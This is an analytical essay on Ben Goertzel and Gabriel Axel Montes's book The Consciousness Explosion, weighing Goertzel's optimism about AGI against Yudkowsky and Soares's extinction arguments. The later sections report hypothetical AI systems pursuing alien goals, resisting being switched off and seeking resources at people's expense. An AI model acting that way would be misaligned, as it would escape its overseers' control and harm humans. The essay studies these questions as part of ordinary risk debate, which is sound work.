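# Ben Goertzel's "The Consciousness Explosion" and its case for optimism about AGI

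## The book, its authors and the argument in outline

*The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes, is a book about how machines far more intelligent than people could affect human life. Its subtitle, *A Mindful Human's Guide to the Coming Technological and Experiential Singularity*, refers to two events. The Technological Singularity is the point at which superintelligent machines advance so fast that unmodified humans can no longer work at the forefront. Goertzel and Montes use "Experiential Singularity" for a matching transformation in what minds experience and how they relate to one another. They treat the two as a single upheaval and argue that humanity will prosper through it only if people rapidly develop their compassion, ethics and consciousness along with their technology.

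"The Consciousness Explosion" says that humans may flourish in the new era "if all goes well". Goertzel has also given reasons for expecting it to go well elsewhere, including in his Substack newsletter Eurykosmotron, a December 2024 paper and a long public debate in 2026.

### Publication and authors

Humanity+ Press published *The Consciousness Explosion* as a 784-page paperback on 14 May 2024 and as an e-book on 12 June. There is also a hardcover, and readers can download a free illustrated version from the book's website. Goertzel and Montes write for "curious and open-minded readers" and want to give them tools to cope and thrive as the changes unfold. The foreword is credited to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics.

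According to Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity*, a September 2024 podcast interview about the book, Goertzel chairs Humanity+, a futurist non-profit, and led the software team behind the robot Sophia. Humanity+ also published the book, so it did not go through an outside publisher. The interview also covers whether machines can be conscious and how anyone would know, whether a self could survive the copying of a mind into a computer, which values AI should have, and universal basic income.

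Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989 and taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before moving into software. He is best known for his part in naming the field of artificial general intelligence. He edited a volume titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he dates to 2005 and says "put that term on the map". He has organised the field's annual research conference since 2006. He also founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general intelligence, and now develops Hyperon, a framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. Since 2017 he has led SingularityNET, which uses blockchain technology to run AI on many machines with no central owner.

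These projects give Goertzel a stake in his own argument, and he is open about it. In 2026 he spoke for two hours with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and expects advanced AI to go badly, in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Shapira asked whether he would turn up a dial that halved the time to every AI research breakthrough, no matter who was about to make it. Goertzel said he would, because "I can get there before these guys anyway", meaning the big technology companies and the Chinese government. SingularityNET also has its own crypto token, and Goertzel was preparing to raise money for OpenBGI, a new venture that pairs a company with a non-profit. His stake matters most when he argues about who should build AGI, because he is competing to build it himself.

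Montes works on AI and neuroscience, and has advised organisations in the field on technology, strategy and communications. According to his biography in the book trade's listing, he also researches and practises "consciousness development". His contribution to the case for optimism is the book, as the newsletter posts and the debate set out Goertzel's views.

### AGI, superintelligence and a date

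Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, including the ability to reason well beyond its training. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence is a machine mind far more capable than any human.

Goertzel finds it hard to take seriously anyone who accepts modern science but doubts that a mind more intelligent than a human's is possible. One of his reasons is that evolution does not push traits to their physical maximum. Nobody supposes that the cheetah is the fastest runner the laws of physics allow, and he sees no reason why human intelligence should be different. He also estimates that a given amount of matter and energy could store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does. Both points support the view that intelligence far above the human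 level is possible, but they do not show how soon anyone will achieve it.

For that Goertzel relies on a forecast. He told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029, with 2027 possible and a slip to 2032 also possible. Clearly superhuman systems would follow within six to twelve months, and systems far beyond human ability one or two years after that. The 2029 date is originally that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plotted the growth of computing power and estimated when an ordinary computer would match the human brain. Kurzweil put the Singularity itself at 2045. Goertzel thinks the second stage will take much less time, for the following reasons:

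- A human-level AGI could rewrite its own software. Today's software wastes much of the hardware it runs on, so Goertzel expects a gain in efficiency of ten to a hundred times without a single new chip.
- The same AGI could adapt existing chip factories to its own needs. This might bring another gain of similar size after a year or two.
- Somewhere along the way it might invent an entirely new kind of hardware.

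When asked why the first step should take months when it might take a week, Goertzel answers that an AGI might be wary of damaging itself, just as a person able to rewire their brain with a soldering iron would probably go slowly. But this makes the pace depend on the AGI's circumstances. He concedes that competition between two rival powers, each with an AGI that had to outgrow the other's, could remove this caution.

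Goertzel has forecast human-level AGI too early before. In the 2000s he gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He argues that the world did not really try until ChatGPT persuaded companies and governments to spend. He may well be right, but the condition in his title also made the earlier forecast very hard to prove wrong. His 2029 forecast is easier to test because the effort he asked for is now under way.

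A curve of computing power can give roughly the right date for AGI without showing what sort of mind will arrive, and optimism about AGI depends on the sort of mind. Goertzel credits Kurzweil with the broad trajectory but says that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI systems have acquired human-level abilities. He expects large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to be one component of an AGI whose main reasoning loop is built differently.

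### Where the question came from

Goertzel came across the question of what such machines would be for in about 1973, in a second-hand copy of *The Prometheus Project* (1968) by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), a short appreciation by a fellow physicist, counts the book among the first serious treatments of AI and genetic engineering outside science fiction. As Goertzel remembers it, Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades, along with tiny machines able to build anything and a cure for ageing. Humanity would then have to decide whether to use all this for "wild consciousness expansion or pointless rampant consumerism", and how to make that decision. Goertzel recalls a proposal that the United Nations should distribute computers worldwide so that everyone could vote.

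This recollection comes fifty years later and gets at least one detail wrong (Feinberg taught at Columbia, not Princeton). The literary scholar Colin Milburn (2019) went back to the text, and in *Ahead of Time* he describes a broader inquiry into which long-range goals humanity should set itself, with people from all over the world taking part in the choice. Expanded consciousness was one candidate. Feinberg thought the gravest fault in the human condition was its finitude, because people lack the power to do much of what they want and then they die. He considered whether they might be better off sharing a common consciousness through some form of artificial telepathy. At the extreme, he imagined consciousness extended until it was "coextensive with the universe", though he admitted that it is hard to feel intuitively what life with a shared consciousness would be like. The theme was therefore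 present in 1968, but the stark choice between consciousness and consumerism may owe something to Goertzel.

The proposal quickly drew criticism from the physicist Lewis Branscomb, who reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in November 1969, shortly after becoming head of the US National Bureau of Standards. Feinberg wanted to involve perhaps hundreds of millions of people and hoped for an international convention within two years. In *The need for long-range goals*, Branscomb replied that choosing goals was easier than achieving them. Americans, he argued, would gladly vote to abolish poverty and had the wealth to do it, yet poverty persisted. He objected even more strongly to Feinberg's wish to transform human beings into something very different, because he trusted neither himself nor anyone else with that task. For the long run, he advised keeping humanity's options open.

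Branscomb's worry applies to any programme for remaking minds, and Feinberg's own reasoning strengthens it. According to Milburn, Feinberg expected that humans who had changed their biology would probably not want their old attributes back, which would make the change hard to reverse. The people who might have regretted it would no longer exist, so if the new minds said they were content, that would be weak evidence that their predecessors chose well.

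Goertzel took up Feinberg's first question but answered the second differently. He told Shapira that a rational, democratic world government that sets the pace of AGI for the common good is a pleasant idea for science fiction but unlikely in the next few years. He proposes instead that many parties build and govern AGI.

In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) developed his thinking about consciousness into Cosmism, which he defines as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He recommends "joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings", a continuing effort to understand the universe, and a readiness to revise any belief. He already expected technology to let minds expand far beyond the limits of the human brain, and he argued that engineering alone could not make sense of this. For example, judging whether an AI is sentient requires some account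 of awareness, and judging whether a technique confers immortality requires knowing what a self is, so that one can tell whether it has survived.

Goertzel also acknowledges that no one can prove Cosmism by science or mathematics, and that a person or group may adopt it or not. His later optimism also depends on values, since someone who values continuity or safety above growth could accept all his forecasts and still regard the result as a loss.

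### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and Goertzel's oldest opponent in this debate, began as something of an ally. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now known as MIRI. The two came to know each other in the late 1990s through the Extropy email list, a forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits. Many members assumed that humans with some upgrades would stay in charge. Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to a minority, perhaps a tenth of the list by Goertzel's estimate, who thought it obvious that machines could far surpass any human.

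Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed on what to do about it. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky came to New York in 2000 to visit Webmind, Goertzel's company, which was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. Yudkowsky wanted the staff to consider stopping, or at least to think very hard about safety. During the visit he also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing in order to create AGI himself. Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter for the volume that made the term AGI known, and for a time in the 2000s Goertzel was head of research at the Singularity Institute. The two tried to reconcile their positions there, without much success, and parted on friendly terms. This is Goertzel's account, given partly to show an inconsistency in his opponent. He has since answered Yudkowsky at length twice, in 2010 and in 2025, the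 second time in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Goertzel agreed with Shapira that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that a much weaker AI could too if someone connected it to the world's weapons. But he rejects the inference that because AI might do this, it almost certainly will. Asked for his own probability of catastrophe, he jokingly answered "π percent", because he believes there is no rational way to estimate it.

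However, Goertzel also believes that a world without AGI is dangerous, given nuclear arsenals, future bioweapons and the people in charge of them. This is a large part of why he doesn't want to wait. The case for hurrying requires the danger of going without AGI to outweigh the danger of building it soon, so his refusal to put a figure on either weakens his argument.

His optimism therefore has to draw on reasons for expecting a good outcome, over and above the uncertainty of the bad one. Those reasons come down to four premises:

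1. The Technological Singularity can enlarge what humans and machines experience.
2. Minds like ours, as they become more intelligent, tend toward wider compassion.
3. An AGI that starts out with good goals can keep them while it modifies itself.
4. The right builders can get there in time.

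## What it means for consciousness to expand, and for humans to merge with machines

Goertzel and Montes think superintelligence will change people's inner lives as well as medicine and industry, so they speak of an Experiential Singularity alongside a technological one. Whether this change goes well for humans depends partly on how quickly they develop their own compassion, ethics and consciousness.

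Goertzel had the main idea twenty years before the book. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) described the Singularity as a radical change in the nature of experience as well as in technology. He compared it to the emergence of language, civilisation and rational thought, which turned the experience of proto-human animals into human experience. Evolution might need millions of years to produce another change that large, but technology could do it much faster. The comparison makes a great change in experience plausible, but it doesn't show that the change would be an improvement or that today's humans would get to enjoy it.

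### Three meanings of "more consciousness"

People who talk about expanding consciousness may have any of these in mind:

- More minds: the universe comes to contain more beings that have experiences, such as conscious machines.
- Richer experience: a single mind comes to perceive, feel or understand more, or enters states it could not reach before.
- Wider concern: a mind comes to care about more beings than it used to.

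Goertzel argues for all three. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, he asks why anyone should build superhuman minds when simpler machines could do most of the useful work. He answers that helping new minds come into existence is valuable in itself, as helping other people is, and he expects those minds to feel joy beyond human capacity. The book's description includes a call for wider concern, in the form of developing compassion. Montes and Goertzel (2020) focus on richer experience in *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*. They propose that non-ordinary states of consciousness offer insight into what a mind is, and that engineers could use this insight in designing AI.

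Even Goertzel is unsure how much such states reveal. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Rewards with Dr. Ben Goertzel*, he told the podcast host Stephan Spencer about psychedelic experiences in which he seemed to converse with infinite-dimensional intelligences. He said he had no idea whether he had really done so or a drug had stimulated some nerve in his brain. These states are good evidence that a human brain can have experiences far outside the everyday range, but much weaker evidence about anything beyond the brain.

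None of the three kinds of expansion guarantees the others. A data centre might run a million conscious programs, each with a very dull inner life. Someone can have an overwhelming experience and care about nobody. Goertzel describes a crack high, for example, as a brief rush of unity that the drug produces by shutting down much of the mind. A person who starts giving money to strangers abroad has widened their concern without entering a new state of consciousness.

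The three can also conflict. Goertzel thinks of compassion as the joining of patterns in different minds. For example, Bob feels for Jim, who has lost his wife, because Bob's mind also contains the pattern of such a loss. But a mind that joined with everything would lose the boundaries that make it a separate mind, so unlimited compassion would leave fewer minds. Goertzel cites Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who goes mad from feeling for people whose needs contradict one another. Goertzel therefore recommends as much compassion as a mind can hold without falling apart, and adds that hardly anyone comes near the limit.

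The book's thesis also requires human ethics to keep up with technology, but Goertzel told Spencer that technology was clearly advancing exponentially and human consciousness was not. He pointed to growing tribalism and narrow-mindedness. One remedy he mentioned was Path Form, a programme of consciousness practices for AI developers that Montes was working on, in the hope that developers in a better state of mind would make better decisions. However, enlightened developers may not have much influence if owners decide how people use a technology. By Goertzel's own account, researchers developed face recognition mostly out of neutral academic curiosity, and others then used it mainly for espionage and secondarily for selling things.

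### Could a machine have experiences?

Conscious machines would be by far the largest source of new minds. Goertzel's openness to them comes partly from panpsychism, the view that everything has some awareness. He adapts a line from Orwell's *Animal Farm*: "All entities are aware, but some are more aware than others." A rock's awareness would be nothing like a person's. He describes what people ordinarily call consciousness as a "theater" of reflective attention, borrowing the term from the psychologist Bernard Baars. This theater brings together the mind's different kinds of memory and processing, and tries out combinations of the few things in focus. Because its resources are limited, it does this partly cut off from the rest of the mind. Meditation and psychedelic drugs may reopen the connection.

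If all matter already has some awareness, as panpsychism holds, an engineer who creates a new mind is only organising matter so that it supports reflective attention. This view makes machine awareness easy to accept, but it leaves open whether a given machine has the kind of consciousness that makes a human life valuable.

Goertzel is not fully confident in this view. He told Spencer that he tends to see consciousness as the ground of reality and the physical world as something that minds construct together. But he was torn between this and expecting new physics to explain what now seems spooky, such as telepathy and precognition. He finds the evidence for both strong, though most scientists do not. In 2026 he told Shapira that it is worth arguing about whether a digital computer can be conscious or whether consciousness needs a quantum computer.

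In *The Feeling of Life Itself: Why Consciousness is Widespread But Can't be Computed*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argues that consciousness is common in nature but denies it to digital computers. He defends integrated information theory, which ties experience to how the physical parts of a system act on one another. The parts of an ordinary computer chip interact very differently from neurons, so on this theory a computer could simulate a brain perfectly, and behave just as intelligently, with almost no experience.

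Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that experience probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how a living body regulates and sustains itself. Intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, but on this view a machine could be intelligent without being conscious.

Much of the disagreement is about what experience is. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, and if experience is similar, the right program will produce it on any hardware. But a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer wet, and if experience is more like rain, the program will only produce a description of it. No accepted test can decide between these views, and asking the machine is of little use, because a system trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

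If Koch or Seth is right, a digital AGI would add little or no new consciousness. The rest of Goertzel's thesis could still hold: AGI might cure diseases and give people more time and better tools for exploring their own minds, and people could become more compassionate. Some other kind of hardware might also support experience. Goertzel allows for this when he discusses moving human minds into computers. If a digital computer can't emulate the brain's functions, he would build a quantum computer or whatever else was needed. But on Koch's view, a computer could perform all these functions without experience, and since nothing would visibly fail, nobody would have a reason to change the hardware.

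### Ways of merging, and the choice to stay human

The mildest form of merging is a link between a brain and a computer. Goertzel imagines people seeing at night, sensing weather satellite data as directly as they now see and hear, or having a calculator and an encyclopaedia instantly available in their minds. Links between brains could transmit emotions as well as ideas. People could also program themselves to concentrate on studying for eight hours, say, or to stop falling for the wrong partners. Such programming could strengthen a person's will or give someone else control of it, depending on who writes the program.

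Ray Kurzweil expects much more from such links. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* predicts, according to Publishers Weekly's review, that from around 2045 people will use them to extend the brain's cortex with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The biological brain would remain, so this kind of merging could enrich experience even if computers don't experience anything.

Links among many brains and machines might produce a mindplex. Montes and Goertzel define this as a set of individuals, human or AI, and a collective global brain that encompasses them, with each individual and the whole having its own theatre of consciousness at the same time. A company is not a mindplex because only its members are conscious, and a group that fused completely would not be one because only the whole would be conscious. Goertzel told Shapira that Yudkowsky coined the word at Goertzel's request.

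Goertzel thinks society is already a kind of global brain that lacks a reflective theatre of its own. AGI systems might supply one by finding patterns across the internet and feeding back information that steers what people think about. This was the original plan of his company Webmind. A person could join through an implant, giving up much of their individuality for a feeling of oneness with a greater mind. Or they could own a phone, car and household appliances that were all part of the same intelligence. Goertzel says people who chose the second option would keep their autonomy, but also that the global brain would influence and condition everything they did. He expects nearly everyone to join, just as nearly everyone has adopted other convenient technologies.

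It is easier to see how a mindplex could coordinate people than how it could have experiences in addition to theirs. According to integrated information theory, the group and its members could not both be conscious, because when conscious systems overlap, only the most integrated one has any experience. A conscious group mind would then replace the minds of its members, which a mindplex is supposed to avoid.

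The most radical option is uploading, the transfer of a mind from its brain to a computer or robot. Goertzel expects this to become possible by the end of the century at the latest. He suspects that a human mind placed in an ordinary computer might quickly become non-human, because minds depend so much on bodies. To prevent this, the computer or robot might have to reproduce the important features of a human body without its rapid decay.

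People could also choose to stay human. Goertzel predicts that the great majority will choose to become more than human, gradually or quickly, and says that others should respect the choice of those who do not. But he writes that any permanent guarantee of human well-being after the Singularity will be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful, controlled ascent for those who want to change slowly.

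### Joy, growth and choice

In his 2004 essay, Goertzel developed a standard for judging whether any of these futures would be good, which he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He began with happiness alone and found that it would favour a universe consisting of one endless wave of pleasure, perhaps with no thought or individual life in it. So he added growth, by which he means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a rule that maximised only joy and growth would probably not keep humans around, since they are far from maximally happy and other beings might make better use of the same matter. He therefore added choice, so that beings may decide their own fate, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation.

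Choice is one of three values, and Goertzel says it is not absolute. When two beings want incompatible things, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. Suppose a thousand people want to keep their valley as it is, and a superintelligence wants to build a computer there that would host a million joyful minds. If those minds are really conscious, the principle seems to favour the superintelligence, which means people would lose their right to refuse once their refusal prevented enough happiness and growth.

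Goertzel considered a stricter version that puts choice first and uses joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He preferred the more flexible version because under the stricter one everyone might retreat into private video games and stay there forever, unhappy and unchanging. By the end of the essay, he admitted that he was also strongly inclined toward the stricter version. He also gave little weight to preserving what already exists. If the universe were so full that anything new had to replace something somebody treasured, he would choose growth, though he doubts it will ever be that full.

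Goertzel admits that this principle suits modern urban America better than many other cultures, which is a serious limitation in a standard for the future of all minds.

### A person who uploads

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons with electronic parts, one at a time, over several years. She asked for the procedure, stays awake throughout and never notices a break. Goertzel would say she has survived, since he considers a mind continuous if it changes smoothly and feels at each stage that it is preserving itself. He would also call this growth, because her old patterns develop into new ones.

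A machine could instead scan her brain in an afternoon and start up a copy. Goertzel holds that an upload is the same mind as the original in the sense that a person at 4:15 is the same mind as at 4:14, because the patterns carry over. But the original woman would still be in the room, and from then on she and the copy would have different experiences. Goertzel accepts that one stream of awareness could split into several, and Kurzweil, according to Publishers Weekly, raises the possibility that a single consciousness might somehow encompass all the copies. Neither idea helps the original much if someone then destroys her body. If she had not agreed, this would violate her choice. If she had agreed because she expected to wake up as the copy, she would have risked her life on a disputed theory of identity.

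Goertzel thinks rebuilding a person from their writings and videos might capture their essence. But he ranks it below other forms of uploading because it mostly replaces old patterns with similar new ones.

If digital hardware can't support experience, even the gradual procedure is a hidden disaster. Each new part does the work of the neuron it replaces, so the woman goes on saying that she feels like herself, even after she has stopped feeling anything. An observer applying Goertzel's test could rely only on those reports. The philosopher David Chalmers draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case. He finds it hard to believe that a rational person's experience could fade without her noticing, and infers that a replacement which preserves the brain's functional organisation would preserve experience too. Anyone who sides with Koch has to accept that a person could be this wrong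 about her own experience.

Even if uploads are conscious, changing too quickly could be a problem. Goertzel writes that when a mind changes too fast to feel itself changing, the result is more like one mind dying and another being born in the same vehicle. He expects machines to go from human level to far beyond it within about three years. A person who tried to keep up with them might not survive the change, but changing slowly enough to survive would mean falling far behind. Goertzel would let each mind decide for itself and hopes that someone will find a way around the dilemma. Gradual uploading therefore succeeds by his values if machines can be conscious and the person is content not to be at the forefront.

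### A future without humans

Goertzel prefers a joyful, free and growing world without humans to a static, depressing, fascist one that humans dominate. In 2004 he wrote that leaving a legacy of voluntary joyous growth matters much more than whether the human race continues for millions of years.

By these values, a future without humans is a success if they all chose to become something else, but it would be a grave violation of choice if machines killed them or forced them to change. In the 2004 essay, Goertzel even finds a certain beauty in a species that recognises when its time is over and ends itself gracefully, although he says he is being deliberately outrageous and does not want this to happen.

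But the rule for settling conflicts weakens this protection. If machines could create more joy and growth with the matter humans use, they would have an argument for taking it, and the principle as Goertzel states it gives humans no veto. He thinks such a conflict is very unlikely because humans will be too weak to get in the way of superhuman minds, but that weakness would also make humans easy to push aside.

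Consent is also a difficult test. In 2004, Goertzel doubted that anyone could honestly guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now. He rejected both lying to them about this and launching the change against the will of most people. He preferred to persuade the majority that the rewards are worth the risks, at which point, he wrote, "democracy is satisfied". The minority who still refused would face the same risks without having agreed to them.

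*The Consciousness Explosion* sets a different standard. Its description speaks of a humanity that will "not only survive but prosper", with human beings flourishing in their own ways. A solar system without humans fails this standard, however happy its machines are, unless humans' transformed descendants count as human. A reader could therefore share the hope in the book's description and still reject the values in Goertzel's earlier work, by which the end of humanity can count as a success. If the machines have no experiences, this future might look exactly the same from the outside, but it fails by every standard considered here because nobody would be there to feel joy or make a choice.

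## Whether more intelligent minds would be more compassionate

Goertzel expects minds descended from ours to care about more beings as they become more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about nobody, and they base this on how companies make AI today.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and someone can usually explain what each line does. To make a large language model, developers instead start with billions of numbers and run an automatic procedure, gradient descent, that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's score on its training task. In the online resources for Chapter 2 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call this "grown, not crafted". Choosing how the model is scored doesn't let developers choose the goals of the finished system.

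The online resources for the book's fourth chapter, ["You Don't Get What You Train For"], compare AI training with natural selection. Selection favoured whichever genes got themselves copied, yet it produced people who use contraception. Many people want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* that this isn't the same as wanting to spread one's genes. They once ran an online poll about paying a superbeing one dollar so that next year a million children would each be born with one of your chromosomes, though you would never know them. A creature that cared about genetic fitness would pay at once, but the offer contains almost nothing that human parents want.

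Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what developers reward and what a powerful AI pursues. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they say that the AI will steer toward something that looks weird and pointless to people, even if its creators ask for nothing evil and it doesn't resent them. They write that "our extinction would be a side effect." Soares made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that people tend to die if machines don't care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

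In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel overstates their position when he accuses them of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible". Their claim is about a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. The difference matters because Goertzel also doubts that scaled-up language models will become AGI, and he designed Hyperon as an alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right about the big companies' systems without having shown anything about Hyperon. However, Hyperon includes neural networks, so part of it would also be grown rather than designed.

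### A mind that outgrows its goals

Goertzel mainly objects that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure optimization, the selection of whatever actions best achieve a goal. He prefers the idea of open-ended intelligence, which David Weinbaum developed with Viktoras Veitas at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. On this view, an intelligence is a self-organizing system with a drive to keep its identity and boundaries (individuation) and a drive to grow into new forms (self-transcendence). The two drives conflict but also depend on each other. Weinbaum and Veitas see the same process in brains, beehives and slime moulds, where many different parts reach higher levels of coordination without anyone setting them a goal.

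Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, used this idea against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book has the same title. Bostrom worried about a superintelligence with a foolish goal, such as turning the universe into paperclips. Goertzel answered that goals describe real minds poorly. People change their goals constantly, and the goals they profess have limited influence on what they do. As a child grows up, she becomes interested in different things, as well as better at achieving what she wanted at the age of four. A machine that had to maximize its original goal forever could not develop this way, and Goertzel finds it very unlikely that such a machine would become superintelligent.

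This is a reasonable objection to the scenario of a machine with one fixed goal. But Yudkowsky and Soares now describe a mind grown through training as having a messy collection of drives, and Goertzel's self-organizing system could fit that description. Such a mind might never make paperclips its goal and still have no use for people.

It is also unclear why a drive to outgrow oneself would make humans safer. Goertzel writes that the development of a mind is "necessarily unpredictable" to simpler systems around it, and humans would be simpler than a superintelligence. If nobody can predict how such a mind will develop, nobody can be confident that it will kill everyone or that it will be kind. When Shapira asked whether the drive makes it safer to hurry, Goertzel called the question weird and then said "on the whole, sure". He argued that the alternative would be to fix the 2026 values of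 one slice of society in a very powerful machine forever. That is a good reason to let an AGI's values change, but the AGI could then outgrow compassion as well as narrow values.

Shapira's own worry was competition. Two computers can each become faster without harming the other, but two agents that become better at getting what they want still "live on the same game board", and one may succeed at the other's expense. Goertzel called this a "very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe", because he doubts that a superintelligence will care about achieving goals or accumulating resources. He agreed that its power to achieve goals would grow enormously by Shapira's measure. But he compared this to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, which is real but has little to do with what matters in his life.

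The children are safe with Goertzel because he loves one of them and their game doesn't get in the way of anything he wants. A developer who wanted to build on the playground could also ignore the game, and the children would lose their playground. Todd, in *why ai wont do what we want by default*, explains why even a machine with good aims might compete with people. An AI that wants to make scientific discoveries will make more of them if nobody switches it off and it has more resources, so it has a reason to protect itself and seek those resources.

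In 2015, Goertzel suspected that such arguments project human concerns onto machines, much as a dog might expect every future super-dog to want meat, sex and a run in the fields. He also suggested that advanced AGIs may leave behind the idea of self-preservation. But individuation is a drive toward self-preservation, and in his 2025 post he writes that open-ended intelligences "seek both survival and self-transcendence". A system that wants to survive needs matter and energy, and it will probably need more of both if it also wants to grow. An open-ended intelligence therefore has a reason to compete for resources even if it never maximizes anything.

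### Minds that people build and raise

Since 2010, Goertzel has objected to the argument that AGI would almost certainly doom humanity because a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had found no clear logical argument for near-certain doom and that anyone who wanted one had to construct it. He accepts that most possible minds would be indifferent to people, but he expects people to create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random.

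The objection works well against arguments based on counting possible minds. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, in which the danger comes from training. They agree that developers will deliberately train AI to be helpful, but predict that it will end up with strange goals anyway. Their comparison with evolution has a weakness, since natural selection had no plan, while developers can inspect a model, reject it and try again. Dog breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders selected for temperament and got animals that are mostly friendly to people. But a breeder can see how a dog behaves when it is fully grown, and the dog never becomes more intelligent than the breeder.

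Goertzel compares the task to raising children. He told Shapira that a parent could raise a child like an attack dog, and the child might one day turn on the parent. Raising a child to be warm and compassionate isn't guaranteed to work, but it often does, and he considers his three adult children evidence of this. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik makes the related point in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence* that every human generation has to pass on the right kinds of goals to people who will live in a different environment, and that caregiving is one of the ways humans do it. This suits Goertzel's case because parents don't have to write down every value in advance.

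Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in and that loving care brings it out. A child is born with a body that feels pain, a need for attachment and a brain similar to its parents', and it responds to faces without being taught. A crocodile raised in the same home with the same affection would not become a compassionate adult.

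Goertzel would therefore build the capacity for compassion first. He wants an architecture with motivation at its core, which tries to understand itself and others and ranks compassion among its top goals. Its developers would then raise it by working with it on beneficial projects. He thinks this is no harder than other major engineering projects and that the real difficulty is funding. But nobody has yet raised an AGI, so developers lack the experience that parents have gained from raising many children. The comparison with parenting shows why upbringing might matter, but it gives little reason to think that engineers know how to build the capacity that children are born with.

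### Mammals, people and institutions

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel thinks it is probably true but calls it "dishonest" because of the words "in principle". He argued in 2015 that the laws of thermodynamics also allow someone's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He is less sure whether cruel or indifferent superintelligences make up a large share of possible minds. His concern is whether people are likely to build one.

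Weinbaum goes further and rejects the thesis itself. He told Goertzel in 2015 that "competence and goal co-evolve and co-determine each other". This is plausible for animals, whose abilities and desires developed together. But such a link would help humans only if greater ability came with goals that are good for humans.

Goertzel cites animals as evidence that more intelligent minds would be more compassionate. In his 2025 post, he says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to be warmer and more compassionate. Humans have a wider range of compassion than most other mammals, which he attributes to their greater intelligence. A person can imagine what life is like for a stranger or a whale, and this makes it possible to care about them.

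Mammals, however, share more than intelligence. Mothers feed their young with milk and stay close to them, so evolution favoured animals that responded to another creature's distress. Many of the most intelligent mammals also live in groups and have long childhoods. Parental care and social life may have produced both the intelligence and the compassion, in which case a machine could be intelligent without being compassionate. Octopuses, which evolved intelligence separately, solve puzzles and open jars, but most live alone and some eat other octopuses. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent mammals, and groups of them sometimes kill chimpanzees from neighbouring groups.

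Human history also gives Goertzel mixed support. People abolished slavery in most of the world and began giving money to strangers on other continents, but they also used their intelligence to build factory farms and plan genocides. In January 1942, fifteen officials met in Wannsee, a district of Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. They were intelligent enough to imagine what their victims would suffer, and eight of them had doctorates.

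A large company can solve problems that no single employee could. If greater problem-solving ability were enough for compassion, companies should be kinder than the people who work for them. American tobacco companies employed capable scientists and still deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Goertzel could fairly answer that these companies were pursuing profit, and that he opposes building AGI around such narrow aims. But that would mean compassion depends mostly on a mind's goals and little on its intelligence.

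Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. Their answer to *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser. Wouldn't AIs too?* is "Probably not." They distinguish between what a mind wants and what it wants to want. For example, a man with a bad temper may wish he were gentler, and greater self-knowledge may help him change because he already wants to. An AI might also rewrite its desires to match its ideals, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to make the ideals as strange as the desires.

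This answer explains how intelligence could grow without kindness, but it doesn't show that an AI's ideals would be strange. Goertzel criticizes Bostrom and Yudkowsky for sliding from "possible" to "likely", and he is right that they give no calculation. But he gives none himself when he calls a superintelligence with foolish goals unlikely. The evidence from mammals makes a kind superintelligence easier to imagine, but it does little to establish how probable one is.

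### What language models show

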